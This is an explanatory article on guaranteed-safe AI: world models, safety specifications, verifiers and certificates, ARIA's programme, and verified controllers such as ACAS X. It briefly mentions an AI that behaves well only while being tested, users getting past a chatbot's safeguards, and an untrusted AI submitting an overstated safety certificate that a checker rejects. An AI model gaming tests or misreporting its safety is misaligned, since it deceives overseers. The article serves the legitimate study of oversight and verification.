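# How a world model, a safety specification and a verifier fit together in guaranteed-safe AI

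## What guaranteed-safe AI proposes

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system may act only when a proof, or a comparable quantitative guarantee, shows that its behaviour will meet a written standard of safety. The guarantee holds relative to an explicit mathematical description of the world in which the system acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024) introduced the name, defined the family and argued for it. Its seventeen authors include the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and several specialists in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to prove properties of software and machines.

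Every guaranteed-safe AI approach has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of what can happen in the world after each action the AI system takes. A *safety specification* is a formal statement, written in the world model's variables, of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* establishes how far the system's behaviour meets the specification under the world model.

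### The trouble with tests

Developers today judge the safety of an AI model mostly by grading its answers to a fixed set of questions, or by asking skilled people to provoke the worst behaviour they can (red-teaming). Dalrymple (2024) pointed out in *Safeguarded AI* that such tests can reveal a problem, but passing them gives very little confidence that a different way of prompting would not reveal one. Users also build models into larger programs that call them repeatedly, and no test set covers all of those programs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

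Sometimes a clean test record does support an estimate of the failure rate. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, then by the same paper's reasoning it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That estimate is a little generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one. The usual 95% upper bound would be about three failures per million miles. Both figures also assume that road conditions stay as they were during the test, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars. The problem is worse for an AI system that can tell a test from real use, since it could behave well only during the test.

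One could instead ask the AI system whether its plan is safe, or ask a second AI to judge the plan. This takes little work, but the verdict comes from the same kind of system whose reliability is in doubt. If the judge has a blind spot, its verdict won't reveal it.

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to become safer in the way bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a deeper theory, the collapse rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

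### Models, policies and proofs

A lift that serves three floors can illustrate the basic ideas. A *formal model* of the lift is a description precise enough to calculate with. It lists the situations the lift can be in, called *states*, and gives rules for how one state leads to the next. If the model records only the floor, whether the doors are open or closed, and whether the motor is running or stopped, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. Omitting the colour of the walls does no harm, but the model also omits the weight of the passengers, which may matter.

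A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action from what the controller has observed so far. This lift's policy is to do one thing at a time, start the motor only when the doors are closed, and open the doors only when the motor is stopped. A *formal specification* defines, in the model's terms, what is acceptable. Here it forbids any state in which the doors are open while the motor runs, which rules out three of the twelve states, one for each floor.

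One can *prove* that the policy meets the specification by listing the nine states that remain and checking that every action the policy permits in each of them leads to one of the nine. The lift starts in one of these states, at rest with its doors closed, so if the check passes, it can never reach a forbidden state. Without the rule about doing one thing at a time, the check fails, because a controller could open the doors and start the motor in the same step when the lift is stopped with its doors closed.

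The list of nine states is a small *certificate*, a piece of evidence that a simple program, the *checker*, can check in the same way whoever or whatever produced it. Finding a certificate for a lift is trivial. Finding one for a power grid may be extremely hard, but checking it can still be routine, much as a sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to confirm. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. People then have to understand that code but not the proof itself. Because checking is easier than finding, an untrusted AI can search for the proof by any method, and the checker will reject a bad one. Even a good proof covers only the model, though, and a real lift may have a worn cable that the twelve states leave out.

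A model can represent uncertainty in two ways. If a door sensor gives a false reading once in 10,000 times, engineers can measure that rate and include it in the model as a *probability*. Nobody has a trustworthy probability for which button a bored child will press next, so the model can instead list every button as possible, without odds, and the proof must hold whichever one the child presses. Computer scientists call this *nondeterminism*, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that it does not mean randomness. A model can use both by listing several possible behaviours for a person, some of them random. The verifier must then cover each one. A policy that has to be safe against the strangest listed behaviour may be so cautious that it does less useful work on an ordinary day.

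### The definition

Under the informal version that Dalrymple and colleagues give as their Definition 3.1 (an appendix restates it in symbols), a guaranteed-safe AI system is one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from one or more world models, one or more safety specifications and a verifier. The three parts have to meet these conditions:

1. The specification encodes how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
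2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification. Where feasible it does so by *over-approximation*, which means that it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more.

The third condition is by far the most demanding. It is also the only one that a proof cannot establish, because a proof takes the model as given.

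In guaranteed-safe AI, "guarantee" covers claims of different strengths. The strongest is a formal proof that the system always meets its specification. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation also counts, and would suit a water tank that may overflow on at most 2% of days. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also accepts estimates of such a bound that approach the right value as computing time grows. These are much weaker in practice, because eventual convergence doesn't show how wrong the estimate is today. The paper's ranking of verifiers from 0 to 10 reflects this difference by reserving "strong guarantees" for level 8 and above, where the verifier can at least quantify what it has not yet covered after a finite time.

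The definition does not restrict how developers build the AI system, which may be a neural network that nobody can interpret. The guarantee holds if the verifier and the world model together establish that the system, or a particular output, satisfies the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the first system with separate components for world modelling, specification and verification was arguably the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961. Their own contribution is a common name and taxonomy for several converging research agendas, and an argument that progress in automated reasoning could make proofs far easier to obtain than they have been.

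### Outputs and outcomes

Some specifications need no world model. For example, an engineer may require an image classifier to give the same answer when a few pixels change slightly. This requirement concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, so a proof only has to cover the network. Dalrymple cites this property, adversarial robustness, as an example of what a specification over inputs and outputs can express, but says that no such specification can define a physical kind of safety.

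The lift example shows why. "The controller never starts the motor while the door sensor reads open" is a statement about inputs and outputs, and a programmer can prove it from the controller's code alone. "The lift never moves with its doors open" is a statement about an outcome. If the sensor sticks at "closed", the lift can set off with its doors open even though the controller satisfies the first statement. Proving the second statement therefore requires a world model, which is a written account of how the sensor reading relates to the doors, how often the sensor fails, and what the motor does when it receives a signal. The twelve-state version above was flawed because it gave the controller the doors' actual state and so assumed a perfect sensor.

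When the outcome is harm to a person, the world model has to cover more, including how the output affects that person. The same dose of a drug may cure one patient and kill another, so the output "give 50 milligrams" can't be judged safe or unsafe on its own. Dalrymple therefore treats the world model as the root of trust and wants it written in a language that humans can read and a machine can reason over, so that teams of humans can audit it.

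Software needs a simpler world model. One example in the 2024 paper is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. Its world model consists of constraints on the programs' inputs and a description of what an attacker can and cannot do.

### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of speculative research, runs a programme to put these ideas into practice. Its budget is £59m, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. David Dalrymple, the first director, designed it around a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that would let an autonomous AI agent operate only within agreed specifications for a given task. Some frontier models would help experts write the world model and the specifications. Others would search for proofs, and a training process would turn another model into a controller that is easy to verify.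 Possible uses included balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains.

The gatekeeper also had a political purpose. Dalrymple hoped for a scientific consensus that this route could make superhuman AI safe to use in under 15 years and yield more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value along the way. Rival powers would then have a reason to agree to use frontier AI only under arrangements with quantitative guarantees.

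ARIA revised the plan in stages. It made the first announcement in November 2025 in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview in which Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled the selection of a dedicated machine-learning team. Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. Many of the abilities the team was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive by default, and ARIA would more likely than not have chosen no applicant.

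ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on computer-controlled physical systems, which were meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with far less risk than a general-purpose chat interface. ARIA says rapid progress had disproved a hypothesis behind the projects, that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical advisor.

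In May 2026, Ammann described the programme's new direction in version 2.0 of its thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA moved £18m from machine-learning work into tools for modelling and verification, again because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. Ammann also thought timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and redirected the programme towards making society more resilient instead. The toolkit still has the three parts. It is meant to let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and certificates, while a small trusted checker examines the results.

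The first application is cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the same month, gives the reasons. AI is making attacks easier, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Proof is a known defence but a slow one. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. AI is good at the search this work requires, and because a compact checker can confirm the result, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) added support for the claim that AI can speed up proof, reporting that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

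Another reason for starting with cybersecurity is that its world model is the easiest to write. ARIA argues that an attack made purely by sending data to a machine can take only a limited set of routes, which engineers could in principle describe completely. Few physical or social settings could be described so completely. ARIA excludes deception of staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, and estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of cyberattack costs. Ammann still lists physical control systems as a target for when the tools mature, though the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

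By November 2026 ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22m. The funding call had set eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one for an independent red team to attack it, and one to review the results. ARIA included the red team because a specification may be incomplete, and a real intruder may take a route that the threat model omits.

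## How the three parts connect

A lift controller can be safe without exception, because the doors are either open or closed when the motor starts. Machines that depend on weather, wear or people can usually be safe only with some probability, so their world models contain probabilities and the proof has to use them. A water tank with three states shows how this works, with arithmetic simple enough to check by hand.

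### The tank example

Water flows into a tank at a varying rate, and every hour a controller sets how hard the outlet pump runs. The world model has three states: normal level (N), high level (H) and overflowed (O). Once the model enters O, it stays there.

An AI system proposes a rule for running the pump, policy A. If the controller follows policy A, the world model gives these probabilities for the next hour:

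| State now | N next | H next | O next |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| H | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| O | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The tank starts in N. The safety specification requires the probability of an overflow within 24 hours to be at most 2%. These figures are invented, but engineers could estimate the probabilities for a real tank from flow records and pump tests.

### The definition in symbols

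Dalrymple and colleagues restate their informal definition in symbols as Definition B.1, and every symbol has a counterpart in the tank.

The policy, π, turns a reading of the tank's level into a pump setting.

The world model, m, takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Returning a set lets one model represent both probability and nondeterminism. For the tank under policy A, each set has a single distribution, which is a row of the table. If a neighbour could also open a second inlet, and nobody could estimate how likely that was, the set would have two distributions, one with the inlet open and one with it closed.

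The specification, ψ, takes a policy π and a world model m and returns a number between 0 and 1, written ψ(π, m). For the tank, this number is the probability of an overflow within 24 hours. If the model lists several distributions, the number has to reflect the worst of them, because without a probability for each, they can't be averaged.

The verifier, V, returns a set of values that ψ(π, m) might have, because the exact value is often too expensive to compute. If the verifier can show only that the overflow probability is no higher than 1.25%, it returns the interval from 0 to 0.0125. The definition also needs a permissible set, which for the tank is the interval from 0 to 0.02. The system passes if the verifier's whole answer lies inside the permissible set:

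[0, 0.0125] ⊆ [0, 0.02]

If the limit is 0.02, an answer of [0, 0.03] would fail, even though the true value might be well under 0.02. A verifier that has established nothing returns [0, 1], which also fails, so the system doesn't run unless the verifier can show that the value is within the limit.

The specification has no meaning without the model, because the function ψ takes both the model and policy A as inputs. Without the model, ψ has no value to compare with 2%.

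If engineers later change the threshold at which the level counts as high, the meaning of every statement about H changes, even though the wording stays the same. Whoever revises the model therefore also has to reread the specification.

The types don't make the model accurate. A model in which the tank never fills has the right type, and the verifier would pass every policy under it.

Definition B.1 also allows for verifiers whose answers improve the longer they run. A footnote gives the condition for this as V(t) ⊆ V(t′) for t ≤ t′, which appears to be backwards. Suppose a verifier has narrowed the overflow probability to between 0 and 5% after a minute, and to between 0 and 1.25% after an hour. The later interval lies inside the earlier one, so the condition should be V(t′) ⊆ V(t). Under the printed condition, answers could only stay the same or widen, and a system that passed after a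 minute might fail after an hour. The condition is unchanged in the third version of the paper, from July 2024.

### A certificate for policy A

Because the system has only three states, a computer can step through the 24 hours and calculate the exact probability of an overflow, about 1.19%. This method tracks every state, so it fails when there are too many to list. A certificate gives a bound on this probability without following the system hour by hour.

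The certificate for policy A gives each state a score, B, which measures how much danger the tank is in:

B(N) = 0, B(H) = 1/96, B(O) = 1

It also states an allowance, c = 1/1920, which is the most that the expected score may rise in one hour. The checker has to confirm that no score is negative, that overflow scores at least 1, and that the expected rise stays within the allowance from both N and H. To do this, it multiplies each possible next score by its probability:

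- From N, the expected next score is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1/96 = 1/1920. The present score is 0, so the rise is 1/1920.
- From H, the expected next score is 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 1/96 + 0.01 × 1 = 21/1920. The present score is 1/96, or 20/1920, so the rise is again 1/1920.

Both rises are exactly equal to the allowance, so the certificate is valid.

The score starts at B(N) = 0. Its expected value rises by at most c an hour, and it stops rising after an overflow because the state no longer changes. After 24 hours the expected score is therefore at most B(N) + 24c = 24/1920, or 1.25%. The score is 1 after an overflow and never negative, so the probability of an overflow is no higher than the expected score, and 1.25% is within the 2% limit.

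The bound is slightly higher than the exact 1.19% mainly because the score also counts days that end with a high level but no overflow. There is about a 5% chance of such an ending, and each one adds 1/96 to the score.

The certificate holds only for a limited time and from a particular starting state. The bound is still under 2% after 38 hours but not after 39. If the level is already high (state H) when the day begins, the bound becomes 1/96 + 24/1920, or about 2.3%. The exact probability from H is about 2.2%, which is also over the 2% limit, so the failure isn't due to a loose bound.

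In *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019) derive the general rule behind this calculation from Kushner's earlier work on random systems. They also let the permitted rise depend on the current score, which often gives a tighter bound.

### Certificates for large systems

The function B is a *barrier certificate*: it is low where the system starts and high where the system is unsafe, and the model's rules limit how fast its expected value can rise. If the expected value never rises, so that c = 0, B is a *supermartingale certificate* and its bound has no time limit. This bound comes from Ville's inequality. For example, if a supermartingale is never negative and starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 50 is at most 1 in 50. Under policy A the tank is certain to overflow eventually, so no supermartingale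 certificate could give it a bound below 100%. The tank's certificate therefore needs an hourly allowance and a 24-hour limit.

Some certificates also show that the system completes its task. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, train neural-network policies together with *reach-avoid supermartingales*. These functions start no higher than 1, are at least some number λ in every unsafe state, and fall on average by a fixed amount at each step until the system reaches its target. With λ = 50, the chance of entering an unsafe state before reaching the target is at most 2%. The method splits a long task into short ones, certifies a policy for each, and combines the guarantees. In a simulation of nine rooms with random disturbances, it succeeded only when it split the task.

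Writing down a score for every state soon becomes impossible. Ten tanks like this one have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combined states, and a single tank whose level can be any real number has infinitely many. One solution is to divide the continuous range into a finite grid and analyse that, allowing for the error, but the grid grows very quickly with the number of variables. The alternative is to make B a formula or a neural network that can score any state.

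*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how to train a neural network to serve as a certificate. A learner adjusts the network until it satisfies the certificate's inequalities at a sample of states. A solver then searches the whole state space for a point where one of the inequalities fails. If it finds one, the learner adds that point to the sample and training starts again. If the solver proves that no such point exists, the network is a valid certificate.

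Checking a neural certificate is much harder than checking three scores, because the inequalities have to hold at infinitely many points. Abate sees an acute need for methods that scale better. Some researchers drop the solver and use the training samples to give a statistical guarantee, which leaves some chance that the certificate is wrong. *Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) describes how to fit certificates to recorded runs of a system whose equations are unknown. This helps when there is no good model, but it leaves people without explicit equations to audit.

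Certificates have scaled to large systems where the system has helpful structure. In a monotone system, a higher starting state never leads to a lower later one. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses this property to replace a check over the whole space with a finite number of checks at a boundary. Its method certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. The exact rules of digital hardware also help. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe (2024) trained neural networks on random runs of chip designs and used a solver to check the networks. The method outperformed leading academic and commercial tools on a set of standard designs. We can infer little from either result about systems without such structure, such as a tank whose users react to what the controller does.

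Training a policy can also yield a certificate as a by-product. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a *value function* gives a policy's expected total reward from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, proved that under a suitable reward, subtracting this function from a constant gives a valid certificate. The theorem applies to policies that meet their specification with probability 1, so it doesn't cover a 2% allowance like the tank's. The experiments used a small grid world where the values could be computed exactly. A learned value function would contain errors, and someone would still have to check the resulting certificate.

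*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a training method that doesn't need a separate verification step. It trains on whole sets of states instead of samples, and if the training error reaches zero, the certificate is valid by construction. This saves time, but people then have to trust the training program, which is much more complicated than a checker. For a guaranteed-safe system, an independent check of the finished certificate would still be worthwhile.

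### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose an AI system proposes a policy for tomorrow. Before the policy can run, it needs a certificate, which the same AI or a different one can supply.

A little algebra gives the certificate for the tank. If N has score 0 and the high state, H, has unknown score b, the expected rise in score is 0.05b from N and 0.01 + 0.09b − b from H. Setting both equal to c gives b = 1/96 and c = 1/1920.

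The checker then repeats the two multiplications above and compares 24c with 2%. It must also confirm that the certificate belongs to the policy, model and specification in use. Ammann lists this as an open problem for certificates that pass between organisations, because a recipient needs good reason to believe that the proof is about this system and not another.

Now suppose the AI instead submits a certificate with B(H) = 1/200 and c = 1/4000, which would put the overflow probability at no more than 0.6%, about half the true figure. The check from N succeeds, because 0.05 × 1/200 is exactly 1/4000. From H, the expected next score is 0.01 + 0.09 × 1/200 = 0.01045, compared with a present score of 0.005. This rise of 0.00545 is more than twenty times the allowance c, so the checker rejects the certificate.

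The checker found an error in this argument for policy A's safety, but the policy itself may still be safe. The checker can report H as the state where the argument failed, and the AI can use that to try again. If no valid certificate arrives before the policy is due to start, a backup controller runs the pump instead. The system will therefore sometimes turn down a safe policy because nobody could prove it safe in time, and lose whatever that policy would have gained over the backup.

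Researchers already use language models in this role. *BarrierBench* (2025) describes a system in which one AI agent looks up similar solved problems, a second proposes a certificate, and a third tests the proposal on data before passing it to a formal solver. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned to write certificates as formulas, so that the search isn't limited to a fixed template. Both systems depend on the solver being correct.

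The solver is a large program that may contain bugs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) points out that fully verifying a mature neural-network verifier would be close to infeasible, and that researchers have instead made one produce evidence that a smaller program can check. For finite models with probabilities, like the tank's, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) built such a checker in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, formally proved it correct, and used it to certify the reference results of a standard benchmark set.

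### Whole policies and single outputs

The loop above verifies policy A as a whole before it runs, so the proof covers every state the model can reach and every action the policy might choose there. The checker finishes before the pump starts, so it can be slow. However, the prover has to analyse the policy itself, which may be a large neural network, and any retraining makes the certificate out of date.

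The verifier can instead check each output just before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for both approaches. If the AI's output is a computer program or a maintenance plan, the verifier can examine that output without examining the network that produced it, which is often far easier.

Checking outputs one at a time may not be enough when the AI acts repeatedly, because small risks add up. Suppose that every hour the AI proposes a pump setting with a 0.1% chance of causing an overflow in that hour. Each setting is well under a 2% limit, but over 24 hours the chance of at least one overflow is about 2.4%.

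The certificate solves this problem by turning the daily limit into an hourly test. A pump setting passes if the expected score an hour later is no more than the present score plus 1/1920. Any series of settings that passes this test keeps the overflow probability within 1.25%, because the argument for the bound does not depend on the settings coming from policy A. They could come from a neural network that nobody has analysed. The 2% limit would permit a larger allowance of 1/1200 an hour.

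The drawbacks of the hourly test are that it depends on the level sensor every time, the checker has to finish before the setting is due, and there has to be a safe fallback when a proposal fails. In the tank example, policy A can be the fallback because its settings always pass. A team could therefore verify a simple policy in advance and let a more capable AI depart from it whenever the AI's proposal passes the test.

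### What each part assumes of the others

The world model, the specification and the verifier can each be sound individually and still fail when combined. The table lists what each one relies on, using the tank as the example.

| Part | What it supplies | What it assumes of the other two | How a broken assumption shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The possible states and the probabilities of what follows each action | The specification uses only quantities that the model tracks. The verifier covers every behaviour that the model lists. | Engineers find that they cannot express a requirement, such as "no leak from the inlet pipe". A second verifier finds a listed behaviour that breaks the limit. |
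| Safety specification | The unacceptable outcomes, the time limit and the ceiling on risk | State O in the model matches a real overflow. The verifier bounds exactly this probability, from the right starting state. | Water reaches the floor while the log still shows H. The day begins in H, but the certificate starts from N. |
| Verifier | A bound on the risk, with a certificate that others can check | The real tank behaves as the model allows. The specification captures what people care about. | The level goes from N to H in clearly more than 5% of hours. The tank never overflows, but the pump keeps it so empty that the building runs out of water. |

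A team can catch some of these failures before anything runs. Anyone who tries to write a requirement about the inlet pipe will notice that it can't be expressed in terms of N, H and O, though a team in a hurry may leave the requirement out and forget it. A wrong starting state is also easy to detect, because the checker can compare it with the sensor reading.

Failures that involve the real world are harder to notice. If the inflow increases, the certificate remains a valid proof about the old model, and the checker still accepts it. Only observations can reveal the problem, and a single bad hour is weak evidence because the model allows for bad hours.

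*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that tests the certificate's inequality during operation. The monitor starts with one unit of play money and repeatedly bets that the score will rise by more than the certificate allows. While the certificate's inequality holds, no betting strategy can be expected to make a profit, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The monitor therefore raises an alarm if it reaches 20 units. A higher threshold would make false alarms less likely.

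The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed faults, and in simulations the monitor was often slow. The best version detected an 8% heating loss in a model building in all 50 runs, but it typically needed about 3,000 observations. Two simpler versions never detected it. In a model of water tanks with a mild, occasional fault, the best version raised the alarm in 34 of 50 runs, with a median delay of 28,507 observations, or more than three years at one reading an hour. When the researchers weakened another controller by 5%, every version missed the change in most runs, but all versions caught a 20% reduction every time. Such a monitor would detect a badly wrong world model fairly soon, but a slightly wrong one could go undetected for years. Most of the work of getting the model right therefore has to happen before the controller is switched on.

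## The precedent in verified control systems

Engineers who build autopilots and car controllers also need an accurate model before they turn the system on. Their methods are the closest working precedent for guaranteed-safe AI, and some of these methods have been used in flight.

Control engineers call the physical process the *plant*. In the tank example, the plant is the tank with its inflow and pump, and the *controller* is the device that applies policy A. The controller reads the level and sets the pump, which changes the level, and an hour later the controller reads it again. This cycle is the *closed loop*. The specification applies to the whole loop because the same policy could be dangerous on a tank half the size.

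*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, S, a model of its environment, E, and a property, Φ. The verifier decides whether the system together with its environment satisfies the property, written S ∥ E ⊨ Φ. If they don't satisfy it, the verifier usually supplies a *counterexample*, a possible run that breaks the property. Seshia later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose framework has closely corresponding parts.

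| Control engineering | Symbol | Guaranteed-safe AI | Tank example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the plant | E | World model | The table of hourly probabilities |
| Controller | S | AI system or its policy | Policy A |
| Specification | Φ | Safety specification | At most a 2% chance of overflow in 24 hours |
| Verification tool | ⊨ | Verifier | The search for a certificate, and the checker |

*Trustworthy AI* (2020) points out that writing E down separately makes the assumptions about the environment explicit. Proofs that cover only a network's inputs and outputs have no E. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) calls these *open-loop* proofs. A *closed-loop* proof covers the network and the plant running together, and is often even harder to obtain.

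### Proving that a car can always stop

A car moves continuously, but its controller makes decisions at separate moments. A *hybrid system* models both, using differential equations for the motion and program-like rules for the decisions. Speed and distance can take infinitely many values, so we can't list every state as we did for the lift. The proof instead uses an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that no step of the loop can make false.

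Suppose a car approaching a stop line can brake at 5 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s², and its controller chooses between them once a second. At v metres per second, the car needs v²/10 metres to stop, so if d is its distance to the line in metres, the invariant is d ≥ v²/10.

- The car starts with enough room to stop, so the invariant is true at the start.
- Braking keeps it true, because each metre of braking reduces both d and the stopping distance by one metre.
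- Accelerating for a second moves the car v + 1 metres and raises its speed to v + 2. The controller may therefore accelerate only if d − (v + 1) ≥ (v + 2)²/10.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), this rule permits acceleration only if the line is at least 69.4 metres away. If the car accelerates from 80 metres away, it ends the second with 59 metres left and needs 48.4 to stop. From 65 metres, it would have 44 metres left and still need 48.4, so the controller must not accelerate. Because d never falls below v²/10, it never becomes negative, so the car never crosses the line, however long the trip lasts.

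The proof depends on the brakes providing 5 m/s². On a wet road they might provide only 4 m/s². A car doing 20 m/s with 40 metres left would still satisfy the invariant, but it would need 50 metres to stop and would cross the line at about 9 m/s.

The controller can take any action the rule permits. Engineers call such a set of permitted actions a *control envelope*. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use envelopes to verify neural networks. They start with an envelope already proved safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. They then use open-loop verification tools to prove that the network outputs an action inside the envelope in every state that satisfies the invariant. Together the two proofs give a closed-loop guarantee with no time limit, whereas tools that follow the loop step by step typically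 cover only seconds. The tank's hourly test uses the same idea, but checks each pump setting as it arises.

The networks in this field are still tiny compared with frontier language models, which have billions of parameters. The benchmark controllers in *Closing the Loop* (September 2026) include a cruise-control network with five layers of 20 units and another with three hidden layers of 100.

Attempting a proof can also expose a bad model. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a modeled highway car in a single lane avoids collisions. While doing so, they found that the written specification disagreed with the simulator supplied for the study. When they tried to fix this, they found many counterexamples that pointed to problems in the environment used to train the neural controller.

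### ACAS X: a proof meets an industrial system

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, the collision avoidance system on large passenger aircraft. ACAS X gives the pilot vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The advice comes from a table of scores, which the designers computed by optimising a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. The scores penalise near-collisions heavily and unnecessary alerts lightly, so the best-scoring advice may not be the safest.

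Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the table's developers to analyse it in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). The table was too large for a direct proof, so they wrote a separate model of flight, proved which advice is safe in that model, and compared the result with the table.

Their specification is unusually clear. A near mid-air collision occurs if two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, so each aircraft carries an imaginary hockey puck that the other must not enter. The model makes these assumptions:

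- Both aircraft fly in straight lines at constant speed when seen from above, and the other aircraft (the *intruder*) also keeps a constant vertical speed.
- ACAS X knows both positions and velocities exactly.
- The pilot starts to comply within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. For strengthened advice, the figures are 3 seconds and a third of gravity.
- The pilot goes on complying until new advice arrives.

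The model does not include air traffic control, but pilots can receive advice from more than one source. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions.

The proof covers even the weakest response that still counts as compliance. For example, an aircraft in level flight has an intruder straight ahead at the same height, and its pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who reacts at once gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. If the aircraft are closing at 1,000 feet per second, the advice has to come when they are still about 6,000 feet apart. A five-second delay raises that distance to about 11,000 feet, or more if the aircraft sinks while the pilot is reacting.

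Calculations like this one, with symbols in place of the numbers, define a *safe region* for each piece of advice. The team proved that if the system issues advice only within its safe region, no near-collision can occur in the model, however often the advice changes. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) explains that the team needed two descriptions of each region. One refers to every future moment of the flight and suits the proof. The other is a list of inequalities that a computer can evaluate quickly. The team proved that the two are equivalent.

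*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that this took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a way to derive the inequalities automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to transfer the safety theorem from the first description to the second through a proved rewriting step.

The team then checked all 648,591,384,375 grid points of the table. With a three-second pilot delay, 97.7% of the points either were safe or had no available advice that satisfied the safety conditions, so this figure is not a safety rate. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table gave advice outside its safe region although better advice was available.

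In one of these counterexamples, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while an intruder 1,200 feet above it descends at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart and would pass each other's altitude well before they met. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off, the intruder passes about 67 feet away vertically some 20 seconds later. The team traced the fault mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing, which the developers began to improve. The developers had also found a similar case on their own by simulation, so this kind of fault can be caught without a proof.

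Many of the 15 billion points were tolerable because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later, whereas the 2015 analysis assumed the pilot would follow the first advice forever. The 2016 paper therefore also accepts advice that the system can still correct in time. Under this test, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

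Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between grid points, and they proved nothing about the interpolated values. A counterexample does not always indicate danger, because the safe regions are somewhat conservative.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the assumption that the intruder flies straight. It treats the encounter as a game and proves that the pilot can avoid a collision whatever the intruder does within set limits. Some limit is necessary because no strategy can protect an aircraft from a more agile one that flies at it.

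Researchers have also trained neural networks to replace the tables. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports that a network needs about a thousandth of the storage and performs comparably in simulation. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2019) proved such networks safe in closed loop for aircraft with bounded dynamics, but found potentially unsafe encounters when those bounds were loosened. Teuber and colleagues used their envelope method to prove a network safe for unlimited time in some scenarios and to map every region of failure in others.

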